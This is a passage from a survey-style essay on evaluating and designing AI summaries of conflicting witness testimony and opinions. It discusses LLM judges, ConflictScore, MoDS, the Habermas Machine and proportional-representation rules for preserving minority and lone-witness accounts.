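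No similarity cut-off can fix this, because two sentences that are both very close to a third must also be close to each other. If a contradiction has a similarity of 0.96 with each of two sentences that agree, those two sentences must have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.96² − 1, or 0.84. A program that treated high similarity as a sign of contradiction would therefore flag many paraphrases too. The scores work better for topics, and they can still show that a summary never touches on a subject. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers also use them to grade whether answers are correct, which is much riskier.

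Models that read both texts together are a better choice for finding contradictions between nearly identical texts. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, tested GPT-4 on pairs of generated texts. GPT-4 found about 80 per cent of the conflicts when one text was a copy of the other with the answer changed, and 69 per cent when the texts were written separately. Several weaker models missed most of the conflicts, though they were nearly always right about those they reported. A researcher who relied on one of these weaker models would overestimate how much witnesses agreed.

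### Asking a model what is missing

An LLM judge can read for meaning, but it often misses omissions. Fox and colleagues made 293 medical notes that each lacked one fact and 202 that each had one fact added or altered, and paired every note with a correct counterpart. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the notes with access to the consultation transcript. When a fact was wrong or invented, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, and guessing would give 50.

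Real summaries have no correct version to compare them with, so a judge has to assess each one on its own. The best of the model judges that gave scores flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise. Rewording the prompt and taking several votes didn't make the judge usable. Doctors in an earlier study also missed most omissions, but they caught them about as often as other errors, so the tendency to miss omissions in particular may be specific to models.

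Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each. One version flagged 24.6 per cent of notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of complete ones, and a cheaper version flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent. Most omissions still went unnoticed, especially when the missing fact also appeared in another section of the note. The judge models used little or no reasoning, to match typical budgets. A second family of models did somewhat better.

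The planted-detail test avoids the hardest part of this task because the experimenter already has the list of details to look for. The judge only has to answer questions such as "Does this summary place the first smoke in the loading bay?" Laban and colleagues studied a similar question, whether a summary covers a specific fact, and found that trained human checkers' scores had a correlation of 0.77 with one another. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, at about a twentieth of the cost.

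Another method needs no verdict from a judge. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | changed source)

Here ℓ is the average log probability the model gives each token of the summary. Δ should be large if the summary contains the fact and close to zero if it leaves the fact out. In 80 pairs based on meeting transcripts, the method ranked a summary with the fact above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, using up to three replacements for each fact. Changing an unrelated fact instead gave results hardly better than chance.

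But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also moved Δ. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the rate with one replacement per fact fell to between 59 and 62 per cent. The method therefore partly measures whether the summary reuses the source's words. Another problem is that changing a detail in one witness's statement may have little effect if three others still contain it.

### How well judges agree with people

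It is harder to judge whether a summary reflects someone's opinion than whether it contains a fact. Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same texts and instructions as their human raters, then compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20 averaged over the four ratings (representation, informativeness, neutrality and approval for policy use). Their own judge, DeliberationJudge, reached about 0.48.

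Its training data came from the 4,500 people who had rated the summaries. Each of them had also compared the summary with a second one on the same four points. The team used 3,600 of these responses for training and kept 900 for testing.

DeliberationJudge is a version of DeBERTa, a small model that reads text and can be trained to output scores instead of text. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one summary, and outputs four numbers. The team put both kinds of answer on one scale so that the model could learn from them, and reserved the two ends for clear preferences between summaries. Training brought the four numbers closer to the person's scores, using a formula that limits the influence of very large errors.

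DeliberationJudge's advantage over general models is smaller on the question that matters most for minority accounts, which is how well a summary reflects a person's opinion. On this question, its correlation with people's judgments was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 when the prompt included five worked examples.

DeliberationJudge also does much worse on unfamiliar subjects. The team collected new opinions and ratings on phones in schools and flexible working, two subjects outside its ten training questions. The correlation fell to 0.20 for reflecting people's opinions and to 0.05 for informativeness. An agency consulting on a new subject would have to collect its own ratings before trusting such a judge.

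The highest possible correlation is also unclear. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the data can't show how closely two people with the same opinion would agree on a rating. If they often disagreed, 0.48 might be close to that maximum.

Zhu and colleagues also report that DeliberationJudge ranks summarising models much as people do, with a correlation of 0.70. This figure rests on five models. Spearman's formula is

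ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With five models it becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/20, so 0.70 means that the squared differences add up to 6. That happens when one model moves two places and the two it passes each shift by one. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 agree with the human order at least this well, so a judge that ranked at random would do so about 12 per cent of the time. For how well summaries reflect opinions, the correlation was 0.60, and a random order would match or beat it about 18 per cent of the time.

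The five models were also the ones whose summaries had supplied the training data. The evidence doesn't show that the judge can rank the other 13 models correctly. It is also weak support for the judge's ranking of closely matched models, and the judge scored three of the five within 0.008 of one another. The gap the judge measured between unusual and common opinions is more trustworthy than any ranking because it appeared for all 18 models, but the judge's errors about individual opinions still affect it.

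### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a text hides disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the text into single claims and labels each source document as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. Older measures usually accept a claim if any source supports it, so they miss these conflicts.

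The method gives two scores, and lower is better for both. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims in conflict. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average over all claims of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

In the warehouse case, ten statements support "The fire began in the office" and two contradict it, so the sentence counts as a conflict and has a ratio of 2/12, or 0.17. "The fire began in the loading bay" also counts as a conflict but has a ratio of 10/12, or 0.83, although the alarm log shows that it is true. The ratio therefore penalises silently siding with the minority five times as heavily as silently siding with the majority, while the count penalises both equally. This makes the count the safer choice for testimony.

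When labelling conflicts in 2,293 test items from existing collections of conflicting documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90 per cent of the conflicts, and 98 per cent of those it reported were real. The team examined 50 of its apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the reference labels. However, most of the documents were short passages about a single question, where conflicts are easier to find than in twelve long statements.

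Three models then wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 contested subjects, using conflicting passages. The table shows the percentage of claims in conflict.

| Model | Plain request | Told to hedge and consider all perspectives | Given detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 52 | 56 |

The instructions made little difference, but the reports may have been better than these scores suggest. The measure counts a document as support if it backs any part of a claim, so all twelve statements support "Ten witnesses saw smoke in the office first and two saw it in the loading bay", and none conflicts with it. If the software splits that sentence into two claims, one about the ten and one about the two, each may count as a conflict. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules pushed models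 towards such short attributed claims, which would lower their scores for following the rules.

Giving a model the conflicts found in its first answer and having it try again can improve its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent. But in one case, a model that had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum, but not chewing it, switched to a wrong answer after the feedback because several official-looking documents stated that chewing was illegal. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so ten copies of an error count as ten sources.

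ConflictScore also evaluates only the claims that a text makes. A summary of the warehouse fire that omitted where the smoke started would get a perfect score of 0. To detect the omission, someone has to check whether the summary includes what each witness said.

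## Which methods keep minority accounts, and at what cost?

Checking a finished summary against every statement takes time, so it makes sense to look for summarizing methods that lose fewer accounts. The easiest is a prompt that tells the model to keep conflicts visible, but this has worked best when the model received the conflicting claims already paired. Researchers have also tried four larger changes to the procedure, most of which help preserve the accounts of a sizeable minority but do much less for a lone witness.

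### Questioning each document separately

Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, built a system for questions such as "Is law school worth it?", on which some documents support a yes and others a no. It works like a panel discussion, with GPT-4 playing the moderator and all the speakers:

1. A search program finds the three passages in each document that best match the question. The model reads these extracts and chooses a few topics, such as cost and the job market.
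2. For each topic, the model picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one.
3. The search program finds the three passages in each document that best match its own question. The model reads one document's passages at a time and lists the facts that support a yes and those that support a no. These facts go into an outline, with the document's number.
4. The model writes a three-sentence paragraph on each topic from the outline, citing the documents by number.

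The team tested the system on 473 sets of about ten web documents, in two collections. The table shows what percentage of the documents the three-topic summaries cited.

| Method | Whole summary, first collection | Whole summary, second collection | Average paragraph, first collection | Average paragraph, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 52 | 59 | 26 | 28 |
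| Summarise each document, then merge the summaries | 82 | 79 | 37 | 36 |
| MoDS | 90 | 87 | 61 | 61 |

Most of the gain for the whole summary comes from reading the documents one at a time, which the simpler method in the second row also does. The extra steps in MoDS mainly improve the paragraphs. In another test on the first collection, the team replaced the separate prompts with a single prompt containing extracts from every document, and the share of documents that contributed to an average topic in the outline fell from 79 to 47 per cent.

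Readers also found MoDS summaries more balanced. In ratings from 76 people, they averaged about 4.0 out of 5 for balance in both collections, compared with about 3.5 for summaries from a single prompt. Readability scores were almost the same.

These scores measure which documents a summary cites, not how much of each it keeps. The outline has about 30 points per topic, and the model condenses them into three sentences. A document counts as covered if any of its points is kept, even if the summary omits the point that only that document makes.

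The search step can also miss testimony. A search for how a robber left the scene may not retrieve the sentence in which a witness mentions a second car. Witness statements are often short enough for the model to read in full, which avoids this problem. Balepur and colleagues also found that coverage rose when their system drew answers on every topic from every document, instead of only from those the moderator picked. For forty statements and five topics, this would take 200 prompts, which an inquiry could probably justify.

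The tests don't show what happens to a lone dissenter, because the smaller side always had at least two documents. The team used only sets of five or more documents in which the smaller side had at least a quarter of them. On average, it had more than a third.

### Settling the verdict before writing

The system that Aghaebe and colleagues tested on film reviews decides what the critics collectively think before a model writes the summary. A language model first records whether each critic praises or criticises seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A program then considers every possible combined verdict, which is a list of seven values, each 1 for positive or 0 for negative. There are 128 of these. For each verdict *w*, the program adds up its disagreements with all the critics:

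D(*w*) = Σ_c Σ_j |*w*_j − *c*_j|

Here *c*_j is critic *c*'s opinion of aspect *j*, and the sum skips any aspect that a critic doesn't mention. The program chooses the verdict with the smallest total. Finally, a language model turns the seven values into sentences and combines them into a paragraph.

Aghaebe and colleagues describe this as a compromise that avoids majority voting, but the formula in their appendix is a majority vote on each aspect. Calling the script good or bad adds one to the total for every critic who disagrees. This choice doesn't change what any other choice adds to the total, so the program always picks the larger group's opinion. If the critics' opinions are graded between 0 and 1, it checks whether their average is above one half. The general theory allows constraints that link the aspects, which could change the result, but the appendix uses none.

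Suppose ten critics mention the script and nine praise it. A positive verdict contradicts one critic and a negative verdict contradicts nine, so the method chooses positive and gives the writing model a 1, with no sign that anyone disagreed. The model would receive the same 1 if the split were six to four, so even a 40 per cent minority is lost before the writing starts. Only an exact tie gives a value in between.

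When only one critic mentions an aspect, however, that critic's opinion becomes the collective verdict on it, because the method doesn't count critics who leave it out. The method also drops anything outside the seven aspects, no matter how many critics mention it.

An LLM judge nevertheless gave many of these summaries good marks for expressing disagreement among critics. The table shows average scores out of 10. For the middle column, the model received the reviews themselves and was told to cover the full range of opinions.

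| Model | Reviews given directly | Opinions merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging helped the two Llama models a lot, partly because without it they sometimes failed to write a summary. For one film, both produced code or instructions instead. The average film had 94 reviews, so seven ready-made sentences were much easier to work from. GPT-5 did better working directly from the reviews. Merging first lowered its score for showing how common each opinion was from 6.83 to 6.23, but raised its score for staying faithful to the reviews from 8.11 to 8.52.

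The judge probably gave credit for contrasts between aspects of a film. One merged summary praises the performances and visuals but criticises the plot, which doesn't show whether any two critics disagreed. The researchers read the summaries of 50 films themselves and found that merging made contested opinions clearer, but they chose films on which the scores had differed widely.

A different formula would not solve the problem. Suppose nine critics like all seven aspects and one dislikes them all. Minimising the total disagreement gives seven positives. Minimising the largest disagreement with any one critic gives three or four, which gives the lone critic great influence but produces a view nobody held. Either way, the reader doesn't learn that the critics split nine to one. The program already has those counts and could pass them to the writing model. Doing this made summaries fairer in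 the earlier tests on product reviews and tweets.

### Letting dissenters criticise a draft

Another approach is to show people a summary of their views and let them object. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system called the Habermas Machine. More than 5,700 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

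Each group member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election to choose the best drafts, and the members ranked those drafts. They privately criticised the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write new versions.

To find out how much the minority influenced the statements, the team used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line running from agreement to disagreement. They then estimated the minority's weight *w* in

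statement = *w* × minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × majority opinion

The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29. In the statements revised after criticism, its weight rose to 0.36, more than its share of the group. People also preferred the revised statements to ones the system wrote without seeing the criticisms.

The revised statements gave the minority more weight but did not necessarily include its reasons. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the average statement moved from +0.42 to +0.28. Either adding the minority's objection or making the majority's claim vaguer could have caused this shift. Participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

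The Habermas Machine is designed to produce a statement that the whole group will endorse, but witnesses to a shipwreck don't need to agree on what happened. A safer version for witnesses would ask each one only whether the draft reports their own account correctly. Asylum claimants in Britain cannot make even this check, because they don't see the summary of their interview. Investigators would have to finish taking statements first, because each witness would learn from the draft what the others said. Historians also can't use the method when their witnesses are dead.

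### What followed the Habermas Machine

In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, members of the team warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then within groups of ten tables, and finally among all ten groups. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage.

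This would be hard on small minorities. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and are seated at random. Someone would raise it at about 40 tables, and at about 32 of these it would have to survive the discussion as the view of one person in ten. Seating people with similar opinions together would protect the objection better.

Others question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who merely found the same wording acceptable. All five members of a group may endorse "any change should be gradual and well explained" and still disagree about whether to make the change.

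One successor, described in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), searches through possible continuations as it writes and favours those that suit the least satisfied participant. Its statements matched that participant's views better than statements from methods without this search. But a single statement that nobody strongly dislikes is still unlikely to contain a claim that most of the group believes is false.

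Methods that rely on participation can also lose dissenters before they write anything. In a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026), respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. In a consultation about AI, the sceptics may be the people whose objections most need recording. The survey didn't show respondents any AI-written statements, which might have changed their minds.

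### How large a group earns a statement

A summary can also consist of several statements that contradict one another, chosen so that every large enough group has one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, borrowed this idea from the theory of electing committees. If *n* people are to have *k* statements, the method matches each person to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people to a statement. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, rules out the following situation:

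- a group has at least *n*/*k* members
- there is a statement that every member would rate at or above some level
- every member rates his or her matched statement below that level.

With 40 witnesses and five statements, a group needs eight members to have a claim to a statement, so seven witnesses who agree perfectly have no claim. A lone witness has a claim only if there are as many statements as witnesses. The threshold also depends on whom the program counts, as the *Titanic* survivors show.

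| People counted | Statements | Smallest group with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 witnesses | 5 | 8 |
| 40 witnesses | 10 | 4 |
| 40 witnesses | 40 | 1 |
| 18 *Titanic* witnesses who expressed a view | 5 | 4 |
| All 92 *Titanic* witnesses | 5 | 19 |

If the program counts only the witnesses who expressed a view, the rule guarantees a statement even for the four who said that the ship sank intact. If it counts all 92 witnesses, the rule doesn't guarantee one for the 14 who correctly said that the ship broke, though it still allows one.

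Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans and used GPT-4o to turn them into five statements. They then matched each statement to an equal share of a new sample of 100 people. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is a strong result for opinions, since people can be satisfied with a statement close to their own position. But a close statement serves a witness much less well if it leaves out something they saw, such as a second car.

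The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the model perfectly predicts how people would rate a statement and always finds the best statement for a group. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the earlier paper, that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes. In their tests on drug reviews and an online debate about improving a city, the method scored higher than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

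### Seven words for a lone witness

Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. In a summary of *B* words representing *n* people, a group has a claim to a statement of *c* words if it has at least *cn*/*B* members, rounded up. In effect, each person controls *B*/*n* words.

Dividing a summary's length equally among witnesses gives a lone witness a small amount of space. In a 300-word summary of 40 statements, each witness's share is 7.5 words. "One driver says the light was green" is seven words, so the driver is entitled to that sentence even if nobody agrees with him. A 20-word version that also said where he was and why he was sure would need the support of three witnesses. In a 300-word summary of a consultation with 1,000 responses, even the seven-word sentence would need the support of 24 people.

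The balanced rule can also leave less room for rare testimony. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares it with an older version that doesn't require each statement to represent a similar number of people. In a set of seven opinions, two very popular ones might satisfy the older rule, leaving the other five places unrestricted. The balanced rule would divide all seven places in proportion to the number of people holding each view, so several might go to near-copies of the majority's view. An inquiry might prefer the older rule and use the spare places for accounts that only one or two witnesses gave.

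The same theory can be used to check summaries made by other methods. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examined a summary made up of statements selected from a larger collection about city policy. Infrastructure and transit were the subject of 21 per cent of the original statements but none of the summary, while urban planning and the environment were the subject of 16 per cent of the original statements and half of the summary. An official could run this check before publishing a summary, though it would be much less useful for a topic that only one person raised.

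### False balance

The main objection to giving every account a place is that a weak claim can then look as strong as a well-supported one. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would mislead the reader, so their rule would give the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space.

Balepur and colleagues avoided the problem by using only questions with equally valid answers on both sides, and they say that a question such as "Is the earth flat?" should not get a balanced summary. But a balanced summary of such a question would still score well on their main measure, which compares the documents a summary cites with an even split. A perfect score is 0. If nine documents support a yes and one a no, a summary that cites all ten scores 0.37, while one that cites a single document from each side scores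 0. Their second measure compares the citations with the actual split among the documents. On this measure, the first summary scores 0 and the second 0.51.

Giving each account space in proportion to its number of supporters works well for opinions, where the reader wants to know how many people hold each view, but less well for facts. Three neighbours who copied one man's message would get three times his space unless the program counted each source once. Even then, a true account from one witness would get very little. Readers of conflicting testimony need the number of witnesses on each side and the evidence for each. For example, a summary could say, "Ten witnesses saw smoke in the office first and two in the loading bay, but the alarm log supports the two," without implying that the two sides are equally strong or equally weak.

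Another possible method is to check facts before writing the summary. The Habermas Machine has no such check, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Balepur and colleagues suggest removing errors from the outline before the model writes. That is risky if the checker relies on what most people believe. Before 1985, such a checker would have deleted the accounts of the 14 witnesses who correctly said that the *Titanic* broke. Marking a claim as doubtful and saying why is safer than deleting it. Prosecutors' duty to disclose a statement likewise applies whether or not they believe it.

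### More work for the reader

A summary that keeps disagreements is usually longer. Giving each of 40 witnesses one 20-word sentence takes 800 words, which is reasonable for a court but not for a minister with fifty consultations to read. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, makes a similar point about group discussions, that AI can combine thousands of opinions but people still have to read the results.

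One compromise is a short summary backed by a full list of accounts. The outline that MoDS produces could serve as that list because it gives the document number for every point. A reader could consult it only where the summary reports a conflict. But the model labelled points yes or no correctly only about 80 per cent of the time, so the reader would still need to check important points against the original statements.

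The reader also has to decide whom to believe, which the software would otherwise have done invisibly. A judge or historian has the training and time for this, but a shopper comparing heaters may not. Balepur and colleagues measured whether people found the summaries readable and balanced, but not whether the summaries helped them make better decisions. A useful experiment would give some readers a summary that presents the conflict and others a summary that resolves it, then compare how often each group reaches the right answer.

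### When a detail identifies the witness

Readers can judge an account better if they know who gave it, but the witness may have reason to stay anonymous. In the Habermas Machine's discussions, participants wrote privately, and the system didn't have to attribute a view to anyone. It is much harder to hide the identity of a lone witness. In the care-home example, writing "a nurse" instead of the nurse's name would not hide her from her employer, because she was the only nurse on duty. Dropping the attribution would protect her a little better, but readers would lose the reason to take her claim seriously.

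Including only statements backed by a large group also protects privacy, because a claim that eight people support is hard to trace to any one of them. But the same requirement excludes the lone witness. An inquiry could instead keep two versions, one with full attribution for investigators and one with vaguer descriptions for the public. If only one person could have known a detail, even the vaguer version may expose her, so the inquiry should ask her before publishing it.
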